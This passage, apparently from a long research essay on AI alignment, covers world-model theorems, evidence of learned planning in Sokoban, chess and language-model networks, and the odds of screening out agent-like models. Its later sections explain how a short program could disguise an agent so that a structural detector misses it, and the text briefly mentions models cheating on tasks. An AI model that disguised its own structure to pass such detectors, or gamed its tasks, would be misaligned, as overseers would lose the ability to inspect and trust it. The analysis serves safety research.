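where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) and t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)).

The mean error is the average gap between P̂ and P over every combination of state, action and next state. The number of attempts in each bet is n, and δ is now the average regret. The analyst chooses γ, between 0 and ½, to separate clear bets (m at least γ) from near coin flips. Dividing by c converts regret into a limit on wrong choices in clear bets, and t allows for the near coin flips, where the agent's choices may be unreliable. O(1/n) is a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

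With γ = 0.25, c is 2/3 and t is about 1.73. If the average regret is 0.05, then δ/c is 0.075. If we ignore the remainder, the mean error is at most about 0.25 for 100 attempts and about 0.09 for 10,000. More attempts can't bring this bound below 0.075. A larger γ would lower that minimum towards 0.05 but would also increase t, so the agent would need to handle longer goals.

These figures are less impressive than they look. In a world with 20 states, the probabilities of the possible next states add up to 1, so they average 0.05, and estimating them all as zero would give a mean error of only 0.05. An agent that always bet on "at most r", like the constant regulator, would also have an average regret of roughly 0.05 despite knowing nothing about the world. The problem gets worse in larger worlds, because the regret must be well below one divided by the number of states before the theorem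 guarantees that an agent knows much. Nayebi's results for partly hidden worlds avoid this by requiring a fair share of clear bets on each side, so that an agent that always gives the same answer does badly.

### Hidden states and random choices

Real systems rarely see the whole state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem of Richens and colleagues to agents that see only part of the state and may choose at random. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the failure rate has to be below one half, because an agent that picks a side of every bet by tossing a coin always gets at least half the best possible chance of success, even though its choices carry no information.

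The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that this is because the goals refer to the real states, whether or not the agent can recognize them. The agent uses its knowledge only to choose its first move, which is a bet. After that, it can do as well as possible by wandering at random until it has passed through the right state often enough, because there is no time limit. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the underlying world at all. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false. The result therefore applies to a rather artificial kind of competence.

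Cifuentes also shows that far fewer goals are enough. The questioner can ask the agent to choose between getting s′ on r visits in a row and getting something else on k visits in a row. These outcomes have probabilities P^r and (1 − P)^k, so the choice shows which is larger, and varying r and k narrows down P. For agents that don't choose at random, the error then shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem.

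*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that doesn't know which of several environments it is in. Suppose that two environments require different actions in the same state, and that any nearly optimal agent will often reach this state in both. Yamin and colleagues show that the contents of such an agent's memory must differ between the two environments, but not how they must differ. To recover the environment's workings from memory, they also assume that the memory can predict the results of a set of extra test goals.

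Nayebi finds a similar gap in environments that the agent can only partly observe. An agent may take the better side of every simple bet about future observations and still not reveal whether it considers an outcome 60% or 90% likely. To find out, the questioner has to offer the agent a choice between that bet and lotteries with different known odds.

### What the theorems leave open

These theorems are about information, and agent-like structure requires more than information. In the work of Richens, Nayebi and Cifuentes, a questioner supplies the goal and can change it for every test. The policy takes the goal as an input whenever it chooses an action. The proofs don't imply that the system stores a goal of its own or would pursue anything if nobody gave it a goal.

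Search isn't necessary either. Richens and colleagues note that they prove a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table could list the right action for every goal and every history. Someone could look up the either-or goals in it and recover every probability in the world from the entries, so the table would contain a world model in the theorem's sense. Harwood's argument rules out such a table because of its length, but it doesn't rule out a compact network that has learned patterns about which actions work and applies them directly.

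The theorems also don't require the model to be a separate part of the system. The questioner reconstructs it from the system's choices, and the information behind those choices could be spread across all of a network's weights. Flint's tangled program, which never stores a best world model, would also satisfy the theorem if it chose well enough. To solve Wentworth's version of the problem, one would have to prove that the system contains a separate model and a separate search, and none of these results comes close to that.

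Only part of Wijk's second step therefore has solid support. A system that handles many long goals must contain a good deal of information about how the world works, at least in the idealized settings of the proofs. It remains a conjecture that such a system must also contain a goal and a search.

### Forced information and free format

Nayebi also proves that two competent agents must have equivalent memories if their average regret on the same tests approaches zero and neither memory keeps distinctions that the tests don't require. The memories are then the same "up to invertible recoding", meaning that each state of one corresponds to exactly one state of the other and a fixed rule translates between them in both directions. Real networks probably store plenty of unnecessary detail, so the result is an idealization.

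Recoding can preserve information while preventing a linear probe from reading it reliably. Suppose an agent has to remember whether a door is open and whether it is night. One network uses one unit for the door and another for the night. In a second network, one unit records the night, and the other is on when either the door is open or it is night, but not both. In the second network, the door is open when exactly one unit is on, so both networks contain the same information. But a linear probe can only compare a weighted sum of the two units with a threshold, so it can always read the door correctly from the first network but not from the second.

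The tasks require the network to have the information, but not in any particular format. A penalty that actually removed the information would therefore make the model worse at those tasks. Nayebi's theorem about memory sets a minimum for this loss. It concerns randomly drawn pairs of histories that end in the same observation, with a test for each pair. If q is how often the memory is identical for both histories even though the test calls for opposite bets, each clear by the margin γ, then the average regret is at least q · c/2. With γ = 0.25 and q = 0.3, the average regret is at least 0.10, regardless of how the rest of the system works.

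A penalty on the format carries no such guarantee. If developers penalize a network whenever a linear probe can read the state of the door, training can turn the first network into the second, which makes exactly the same choices without incurring the penalty and so is equally competent on the training tasks and everywhere else. In practice, the new format might need more units or computation, or training might fail to find it. The theorems don't cover these possibilities, so they show only that penalizing a format need not reduce competence.

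The theorems don't show that a competent system needs a stored goal or an explicit search, so they also give no reason to expect that removing either would reduce competence. Removing one might still narrow what a particular model can do if that model relied on planning, unless training under the penalty produced the kind of substitute that Wijk feared.

The proofs do allow a different kind of penalty, on knowledge that a model's tasks don't require. They show only that the model must hold the information its tasks test. Developers who removed the rest, in every format, could make the model less competent outside its tasks without hurting its training performance. But they would need to work out which knowledge that is, and they would be penalizing knowledge of particular parts of the world, which an agent and a non-agent could hold equally well. They would also have less to remove if the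 tasks were more general.

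## What trained networks contain when no planner was built in

Training might tend to produce systems that search, even if competence doesn't require it. To find out, researchers have looked for planning inside networks built without a planning procedure. Most of this work uses puzzles and board games, where experimenters can tell what a good plan looks like.

### A plan inside a puzzle-solving network

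In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks to play Sokoban by *model-free* reinforcement learning, which gives a network no built-in model of the game. Their main design runs its internal state through the same three layers three times before each move. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels. Three networks built with the structure of a planning algorithm solved between 56% and 84%.

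Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, reasoning that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from little data and benefit from extra time to compute. Their network trained on levels with four boxes, and its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When they made it wait for up to ten steps before its first move, it did about 5% better on medium-difficulty levels, although it received no new information. But a network that had only learned a large set of rules might also do better if it could apply them more times.

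Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network of this design. They trained linear probes on the activations at each square to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Across the whole grid, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and a longer route sometimes replaced one that turned out to be blocked. The routes also became more accurate when the experimenters held the player still for five steps.

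The experimenters then tried to change the network's plan. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, and added patterns from the probes to the activations to mark the short route as unused and the long one as chosen. If the decoded routes were only a by-product of the network's decisions, this should have had little effect. In the last layer, it made the player walk the long way in 98.8% of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6%, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for patterns from untrained probes. The box intervention was less reliable in the first layer, where it worked in 56.2% of cases, compared with 31.5% for untrained probes. This is much better evidence that the network relies on the decoded routes than the study of GPT-OSS-20B produced for its decoded maps.

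In a similar network, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a plan that predicted moves about 50 steps ahead. The network also "paces" in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the mechanism. They found that they could read the plan without a probe. Each layer holds a stack of grids called channels, and a high number in one of the route channels means that the player will push a box from that square in a particular direction. The network builds a route in four steps:

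1. It marks a few squares of possible route next to the boxes, the player and the targets.
2. Learned weights extend each piece of route a little at a time, and turn a corner mainly when the route can't go straight on.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights pass these back along the route and erase it from the dead end.
4. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

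To test this account, the researchers blocked certain channels from carrying information from one move to the next. Blocking all 59 route channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Blocking a random 37 of them reduced it by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. The researchers also strengthened the search by multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4. The network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 grids, then solved a 40-by-40 level. This is only one level, and only its size was new, but the result directly connects search inside a network with competence outside its training.

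Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their network is an agentic "mesa-optimizer", a trained network that pursues a goal by internal reasoning. They have a good case by Garrabrant's definition, since the network represents the targets, the effects of pushes and a search for routes. It fits Wentworth's stricter definition less well, because the same weights both represent where a push leads and extend the plan. Someone inspecting the network for a separate world model and a separate search might find neither, as Flint warned. The search also handles only one kind of goal, and nobody has shown that it could handle another.

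### Strong chess without a search procedure

Conventional chess engines such as Stockfish search through many possible sequences of moves before choosing one. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play without this search. They took the positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move to estimate the chance of winning after that move. A transformer (the type of network behind language models) with 270 million weights learned to predict these 15 billion estimates. To play, it scores each legal move and picks the one with the highest score.

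This is *amortized planning*, in which the search happens before training and the network learns to produce the search's results directly. Memorizing positions can't explain the outcome, since only 1.33% of the test puzzles began from a position in the training data.

Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale, where a player rated d points above an opponent should score about 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament between their network, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an engine that combines neural networks with search.

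| Player | Searches while playing | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's move-choosing network alone | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela's position-judging network alone | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with search | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per move (the teacher) | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The imitation network plays well but is rated 412 Elo points below its teacher, so the teacher should score about 91% against it. Search adds 440 points to the better of Leela's two networks.

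The imitation network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think this label goes beyond the evidence. Online ratings run well above in-person ratings, and nobody has tested these networks at the slow time controls needed to settle the claim.

The ratings don't show how the network chooses its moves. It might recognize patterns that usually go with good moves, or it might have learned to look ahead within its layers, somewhat as Stockfish does.

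### Look-ahead inside a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested for look-ahead in Leela's move-choosing network, without the engine's search. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 or so that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, since these were the most likely to need look-ahead. The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board, so they could test one square at a time.

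For each puzzle, they altered the board, for example by removing a piece, so that the best move changed but the weaker network's output hardly did. As in the GPT-OSS-20B study, they then copied activations from the altered run into the original one, here for one square in one layer at a time. They measured the change in the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

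The destination square of the third move, the player's own next move after the opponent's reply, mattered unusually often. Replacing its activations in the tenth layer lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Doing the same to the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move, lowered them by 0.55 on average, enough to turn 50% into 37%.

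Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting the single number that controls this flow to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles. A simple probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy.

A network can plan even if its architecture has no visible search procedure. Leela's architecture maps a position to a move in one pass, so someone who checked only the architecture would miss the look-ahead. Both chess networks learned from the results of a search, so their history includes a planner, as Garrabrant's widened conjecture would predict. The Sokoban network, however, developed a search from rewards alone.

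Later work shows that the look-ahead goes further but is uneven. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves up to the seventh, though a probe read the seventh with low accuracy. When two lines of play were about equally good, disturbing the later move of one line often made the network favour the other, as expected if it weighs both. About 30 legal moves per position give roughly 30⁷, or 22 billion, sequences of seven moves. A network with 15 layers can't check them all, so it must follow a few promising lines. Cruz could not determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

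Finding look-ahead in a network also doesn't show how much it affects the network's final output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela would choose if its later layers contributed nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move and the final output did not. The look-ahead worked much as usual in these puzzles, but later layers replaced the winning move, often a sacrifice, with a safer one. When they adjusted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

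This complicates both sides of Wijk's argument. A detector could find a search that has little influence on what a network does. A model could also seem narrower in tests than it is, because its later layers suppress good answers computed earlier, and a small change to those layers could make the model output them.

Researchers have studied look-ahead almost entirely on tactical puzzles, which are a poor guide to overall strength. Miłosz and colleagues trained one version of a Leela network further on puzzles alone. Of all the versions they compared, it improved most at tactics but lost about 260 Elo points in games. So even if look-ahead explains much of Leela's success on hard puzzles, it may explain less of its strength in whole games.

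### Chess outside the training data

Wijk's argument is about competence in unfamiliar situations, which none of these ratings measure. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer of the same size to copy Stockfish's best moves. They left out of its training data every position that can arise only when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece, such as one with three white queens. The network fully solved 54.7% of puzzles with such positions and 58.8% of ordinary puzzles. On artificial boards with up to 15 knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's best move.

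It also played two variants of chess against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of the six players in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black must capture everything to win. The network came last in Horde, although it won 107 of its 500 games. Against opponents on a public website, it was about as strong in Chess960 as in ordinary chess. Mészáros and colleagues suspect this is because people also depend on memorized openings, while Stockfish searches the same way wherever the pieces start.

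This gives some support to Wijk's second step, because the players that search kept more of their strength when the starting position changed. But ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde because its goal is checkmate, so the experimenters had to use a version with the rules of chess variants built in. Search carried over to the new game only because people had supplied the rules and goal, while the network had to rely on what it had learned from ordinary chess.

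### Networks as collections of shallow rules

According to a rival account, capable networks, and language models in particular, contain no general search, only a vast number of small specialized computations. A language model has roughly a hundred layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can take to produce each token. On this account, training packs a huge number of circuits that are each only a few steps long into the same weights, and the model selects and combines those that suit the input.

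If this is right, Wijk's second step fails for the models that matter most, and a penalty on search would remove little. Supporters point out that the language models of early 2026 were very capable but mostly didn't behave like single-minded optimizers. When these models cheated on a task, they often seemed to be trying one trick after another, not following a long plan. But that impression predates the attack on Hugging Face, and it comes from watching behaviour. A hidden search could produce the same behaviour.

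Studies of networks' internals provide some evidence for the account. Jenner and colleagues cite work suggesting that networks of this general type tend to add up the results of many shallow circuits. Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nikankin and others, which found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb and no general method. *Chessformer: A Unified Architecture for Chess Modeling* (2026) reports that many of the features its chess transformer learned correspond to standard tactical patterns such as forks, where one piece attacks two others at once. A network that recognizes a fork from the arrangement of the pieces can often play the right move without working out what happens next.

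Leela seems to have several partial mechanisms for looking ahead, which a person would probably describe as one skill. Cruz found that one component matters most when a line ends in checkmate and another when it doesn't, and that some kinds of puzzle hardly depend on either. A penalty that targeted one mechanism could leave the others in place.

Critics reply that shallow circuits can combine into almost any program, so their shallowness does little to limit what the whole network can do. People also act mostly on trained habit and can still plan. A language model can perform many more steps in sequence than its layers alone allow by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back. It can also use internal results from earlier tokens when it produces each new one.

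The Sokoban network supports this reply. Each of its rules is small and local, such as extending a route by one square or passing back a negative number from a wall. Repeated many times, these rules amount to a search that can reject a dead end. "Collection of shallow rules" and "search" may therefore describe the same network at different levels of detail, and a detector that checks one circuit at a time could miss the search.

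*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) makes a stronger claim about behaviour. It proposes that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. One hard case it gives is "chmess", which is chess with slightly different rules. Mészáros and colleagues ran a similar test on a network trained only for chess. The network got worse as the game became less familiar, as the theory predicts, but it still won some games whose goal was new to it. Without a measure of similarity, though, a defender of the theory can explain any result by saying afterwards whether the task was similar enough to the training data.

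### Planning inside language models

A language model produces text one token at a time, but it may select a later word before producing it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count this as planning only if the model has an internal representation of the later word that both causes the word to appear and shapes the text leading up to it. For example, a model that will write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a".

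In tests of the Qwen-3 family, which ranges from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, the ability to plan ahead grew with size. Models that plan have features that represent the coming word and cause the model to choose the article ("a" or "an") that matches it. The models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights were less successful but already had early forms of the mechanism. In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

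*Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between information about a future word that a probe can read and information that changes the output when an experimenter replaces it. Only the second shows that the model uses the plan. The paper notes earlier evidence that the site of planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku moves to the line break.

Choosing a rhyme in advance falls far short of agency. It requires a target and some adjustment of the steps toward it, but not a comparison of different courses of action by their consequences. These studies also test small or older models on tasks that take a few words, so they provide little evidence about how the strongest models of late 2026 carry out work that lasts for hours.

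Much of the planning in such work may take place in text, since models trained to reason write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Sandmann and colleagues describe this as a network-guided search over possible chains of thought, and note that further training builds the successful chains back into the network. That would again be amortized planning, with the model's own written reasoning in place of Stockfish. A penalty on the activations behind a single token could miss a search spread over thousands of tokens, and training could later turn that search into habits that no longer look like a search.

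### How much competence comes from search

Nobody has measured what share of broad competence depends on search. The share seems large in a network that plays Sokoban, because its solve rate fell by more than half when the route channels could no longer store a plan. It could be even larger, since the network could still work out short routes afresh at each move. But this network only plays Sokoban, so the result may not hold for networks with broad competence.

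In chess, the causal evidence for look-ahead comes from about 2.5% of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues started with. They discarded most of the rest because a weaker network could solve them too, and it is unclear how much look-ahead Leela uses on those puzzles. In language models, researchers have traced the choice of particular words to a plan, but they have not done the same for the ability to write a program or prove a theorem.

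Researchers also don't know whether the untraced remainder consists of shallow rules. The Sokoban and chess experiments succeeded because the experimenters could guess in advance what a plan would contain, such as the direction of a push or the destination of a move. They have no comparable list of what to look for in a model that works in thousands of domains. Penalizing the forms of search that researchers can now recognize would therefore affect a small part of what makes a general model competent, and nobody yet knows whether the rest depends on other forms of search.

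## What is left when agent-like models are excluded

Wijk stated his objection in words, without calculations, in a comment under *Tabooing ‘Agent’ for Prosaic Alignment*. The calculations below illustrate when the objection holds. They use invented numbers because nobody has measured these quantities in real networks. Like Wijk, they treat training as random draws, but they add the rule that developers also discard any model that looks like an agent inside.

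### How exclusion changes the odds

The outcome depends on three proportions:

- b is the share of passing models that generalize broadly.
- a is the share of those broad models that are agent-like.
- c is the share of the narrow passing models that are agent-like.

Before exclusion, the odds of drawing a broad model are b to 1 − b. Exclusion keeps a fraction 1 − a of the broad models and a fraction 1 − c of the narrow ones, so

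odds of breadth after exclusion = b/(1 − b) × (1 − a)/(1 − c).

Suppose that 95% of broad models are agents and 10% of narrow ones are, so that a = 0.95 and c = 0.1. Excluding agents then divides the odds that a model is broad by 18. If b is 0.9, the odds fall from 9 to 1 down to 1 to 2, and the share of broad models falls from 90% to 33%. But if b is 0.999, the odds fall from 999 to 1 to about 56 to 1, and 98% of the remaining models are still broad. The developers exclude 95% of the broad models in both cases, but in the second case only 0.1% of the models were narrow to begin with.

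A real detector would also make mistakes. If it misses a fifth of the agents but never flags a non-agent, 24% of the broad models and 92% of the narrow ones remain. With b at 0.9, 70% of the remaining models are broad, and nearly four fifths of those broad models are agents that the detector missed. The detector would have to catch about 95% of all agents to bring the broad share below half.

False alarms do less damage. If the detector wrongly flags the same share of broad and narrow non-agents, the odds don't change and the developers just need more draws. If it flags broad non-agents more often, perhaps because it reacts to any rich model of the world, the selected model is even more likely to be narrow. But then the detector is partly measuring breadth, and the developers depend less on the link between breadth and agency.

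### Why demanding tests weaken the filter

Narrow models tend to fail demanding tests, so b rises as developers test more widely. Suppose a broad model passes every new test, while a narrow one passes each with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. Then 45 more tests multiply the odds that a passing model is broad by about 115, raising b from 0.9 to 0.999. Broad non-agents pass the new tests as easily as agents do, so a need not change. If c also stays the same, the share of broad models among those left by the filter rises from 33% to 98%.

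Studies of small networks show a similar effect. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) compares two kinds of circuit that a network can learn. A memorizing circuit stores the training examples, and a generalizing circuit computes the rule behind them. The memorizing circuit needs larger weights with each new example, but the generalizing circuit doesn't have to change. Above a critical number of examples, the generalizing circuit needs smaller weights than the memorizing one, so training that penalizes large weights should favour it. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a similar switch as the training data becomes more diverse.

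These studies cover only part of what b measures, because their generalizing solutions handle new cases of a familiar kind. According to *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), high task diversity strongly discourages memorizing because the memorizing solution is so complex, but wider networks are less biased toward simple solutions and more likely to memorize. A larger network could therefore have a lower b on the same tests.

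Developers therefore face a tradeoff, because the demanding tests they use to remove models that fail ineptly also remove the narrow models that the filter was supposed to keep.

### When simpler models are more likely

Under hypothesis H, the a and b in the proportions above come from a preference for simplicity. To see how this preference affects exclusion, suppose the prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its shortest description, so a model whose shortest description is L bits long has a weight proportional to 2^(−L).

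Suppose that the simplest recognizable agent that passes the tests takes 100 bits, and the simplest narrow model that passes takes 150. The agent is then 2^50 times as likely as the narrow model. The simplest broad model that the detector doesn't recognize takes either 110 or 160 bits:

| Unrecognizable broad model | Most likely model after exclusion | Its advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 110 bits | The broad model | 2^40, about a trillion to one over the narrow model |
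| 160 bits | The narrow model | 2^10, about a thousand to one over the broad model |

In the 110-bit case, agents make up 99.9% of the weight of the broad models, but excluding them still doesn't prevent overly broad generalization, because the simplest remaining broad model is simpler than any narrow model that passes. So even if Wijk's second step is true of almost all broad models, excluding agents works only if the exceptions are more complicated than the narrow alternatives.

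The example compares single models, but the outcome depends on the total weight of all the models of each kind. There are far more long descriptions than short ones. In the 110-bit case, 2^40 different narrow models of 150 bits each would cancel the broad model's advantage, though there could also be many unrecognizable broad models.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, show how much these numbers can matter. They drew random weights for small networks that turn seven yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no answer. The probability of a particular function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, much as in the example. When they drew the weights from a wider range, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average one. But complex functions were so numerous that the trained networks usually learned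 one more complex than the target and generalized badly.

It is less clear whether large networks have a prior like the one in the example. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) studied networks that run the same layers in a loop and store their weights with fixed precision, and proved that the smallest total weight size needed to compute a complex function is proportional to K / log₂K, where K is the length of the shortest program for that function. In principle, then, weight decay, a common training method that shrinks the weights, favors short programs. But the proof covers only the best possible solution, which training may not find. Musat's preliminary results also suggest that drawing weights at random does not reproduce a prior that halves with each additional bit of program length.

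The lengths also depend on the description language. Switching languages can change every length by up to some constant, which can easily exceed ten bits. The choice of architecture has a similar effect for a neural network. We therefore can't use the example to predict how large the effect of exclusion would be.

### A disguise with a fixed cost

One way to get the strange but broad models that Wijk feared is to disguise an agent. Suppose a short program, the translator, can turn any agent-like program into one that behaves identically but that the detector doesn't recognize. Let the translator's length be c′ bits (a separate quantity from the proportion c). The argument then has four steps:

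1. Take any agent-like program that needs L bits to describe.
2. The agent's description followed by the translator is enough to produce the disguised version, so the disguised version needs at most L + c′ bits.
3. Its weight is therefore at least 2^(−c′) times the agent's weight.
4. If different agents always have different disguises, the same holds for the totals. When the weight of the broad agents is A, the unrecognizable broad models weigh at least A / 2^c′.

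Let U be the weight of the unrecognizable broad models. Exclusion reduces the weight of the broad models from A + U to U, and it can't increase the weight of the narrow ones. Since U is at least A / 2^c′, the odds of breadth fall by a factor of at most 2^c′ + 1. With a 10-bit translator, a filter of this kind could reduce the odds by a factor of at most about a thousand.

A real translator would probably be much longer. At 1,000 bits, the limit is about 2^1000, so the filter could be almost perfectly effective. The argument still matters because the translator's length is fixed, while narrow models get longer as the tests get wider. Suppose the agent takes 100 bits and the narrow model takes 150, plus 5 for every further situation in the tests. With the translator, the disguised agent takes 1,100 bits. The narrow model reaches that length after 190 further situations. Beyond that point the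 disguised agent is shorter, so it is favoured once agent-like models are excluded.

A narrow model's description doesn't have to keep growing, because the model can be a broad one plus a rule that switches it off outside the tested situations. But this doesn't help the filter much. If the broad model is a recognizable agent, the developers would exclude it even with the switch. If it is a disguised agent, the switch makes its description longer, so the broad version remains more likely.

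Alex Flint's recipe for tangling an agent's modelling and planning together could serve as a translator for some agents. But the tangled programs usually need more computation, which isn't accounted for in the translator argument because its prior depends only on description length. If training also favours fast models, or the architecture allows only a limited number of steps, the tangled programs could be much less likely or impossible.

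The argument also assumes that the detector examines only the finished model and that the detector stays the same. If it could examine the short description, it would find the original agent there. Developers who discovered the translator could also update the detector to recognize the translator's output. The filter would then be safe only if no other simple translator existed, which is unknown for realistic detectors.

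Finally, random drawing selects each model with probability proportional to its weight, but gradient descent may never reach a disguised agent, however short its description. It may also reach one more often than random drawing would, if training has already found a model that needs only a small change to become one.

### Why Rice's theorem does not settle the question

Rice's theorem seems to rule out a direct test for breadth that would let developers avoid disguises, whatever the model looks like inside. A behavioural property of a program depends only on which outputs it gives for which inputs. Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that if some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

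To see why, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program is broadly competent. Take any program A and build a new program that first runs A, ignores the result, and then acts like a system known to be broadly competent. If A eventually stops, the new program is broadly competent. If A runs forever, the new program never gets past running A, so it is not broadly competent. The checker could therefore tell whether any given program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

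The theorem does not cover properties of a program's description. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the example of having at most 100 internal states, which anyone can check by counting. This supports looking at structure, since a detector for a visible arrangement of parts can be completely reliable.

But such a detector can't track behaviour perfectly. If it classifies every program and flags some but not all of them, Rice's theorem implies that there are two programs that behave identically, but the detector flags only one of them. At least one disguise therefore succeeds against every such detector. The theorem doesn't imply that every agent has a disguise or that a short translator can produce them, so it isn't enough to support the translator argument.

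A definition based on what a program does while it runs has the same difficulty. If "agent-like" means that the program searches at some point, someone could build a program that runs A first and then starts searching. Deciding whether this program ever searches would again require deciding whether A stops.

Real networks, however, are finite. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that a network with a fixed number of layers always finishes running. If its input has L bits, someone could in principle check all 2^L possible inputs. For a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, that would be about 10^236 inputs, which is too many to check in practice.

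Gumbau Mezquita replies that this can certify only one fixed system, and that no algorithm can certify every finite system a self-modifying AI might become. This objection doesn't matter much to developers who want to examine a single network with fixed weights.

They are more likely to be limited by how much computation is needed. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) studied networks with at most four units per layer. They asked whether any input in one region can lead to an output in another, such as a region of harmful outputs. Even for a single pass through the network, this problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. If the output can be fed back in as the next input any number of times, the problem is undecidable.

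Language models also read back their own output, although real ones have limited memory. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the problem of deciding whether a simplified transformer accepts any input. The problem is undecidable for some idealized versions. It is decidable for transformers that store each number with a fixed number of bits, as real ones do, but the worst cases still take exponential time.

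All these results concern perfect answers in the worst case. Developers need a detector only for the models their training tends to produce, and a filter can tolerate some errors. With b at 0.9 in the first example, the filter could miss one agent in twenty and still leave about half the models narrow. Computability theory doesn't show whether such a detector exists for real networks.

### Structure as a cause, an effect or a companion

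The odds formula requires only a correlation between being broad and being an agent. The reason for the correlation doesn't matter, because the developers only choose which models to keep and don't change them. Similarly, an airline that turns away everyone with a fever will carry fewer people with flu, even though fever doesn't cause flu. If it gave them pills to lower their fevers instead, it would carry just as many people with flu and have more trouble spotting them.

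Gradient descent is more like the pills, because it changes the model. What happens then depends on how agent-like structure is connected to breadth.

Agent-like structure may be one cause of broad generalization. If a model handles new situations by searching for good actions, removing the search should make it generalize less broadly, at least until training produces a replacement. The Sokoban network is the clearest example of a model that relies on its search.

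The agent-like structure may instead be an effect of learning about people. A model that learns enough to predict their plans might develop planning machinery. Removing that machinery could make the model worse at predicting people but leave its competence elsewhere and most of its other knowledge unchanged.

Alternatively, agent-like structure may accompany broad generalization without causing it. The tests would reward breadth, while a preference for simplicity would favour agent-like models. Penalizing those models would then leave the reward for breadth in place.

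Search can cause one model's competence without being necessary for that competence in general. Stockfish, for example, depends on a search procedure, but a network trained to imitate it plays well without that procedure. Removing search from a trained model therefore can't show what training would produce if it penalized search from the beginning.

*validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates the difference between selecting and training through two ways of searching for a French speaker. One person asks people to translate a phrase until someone can, and finds a real French speaker. Another puts up a poster offering a million pounds to anyone who can say a certain sentence in French, and the first passer-by asks ChatGPT for the translation and collects the money. Passing the second test is not evidence of speaking French, because people could prepare for it.

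Developers could follow the first approach by keeping the agency detector out of training and using it only to reject finished models. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post about Bob, agrees that some measures are better kept in reserve but argues that others are more useful in training. Keeping a measure in reserve can require many full training runs. In the first example, with a perfect detector, developers would need to train about seven passing models on average to find one that isn't an agent if b is 0.9, and about 20 if b is 0.999. With b at 0.999, the model they accepted would almost certainly be broad anyway.

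### Models with equal scores can differ inside

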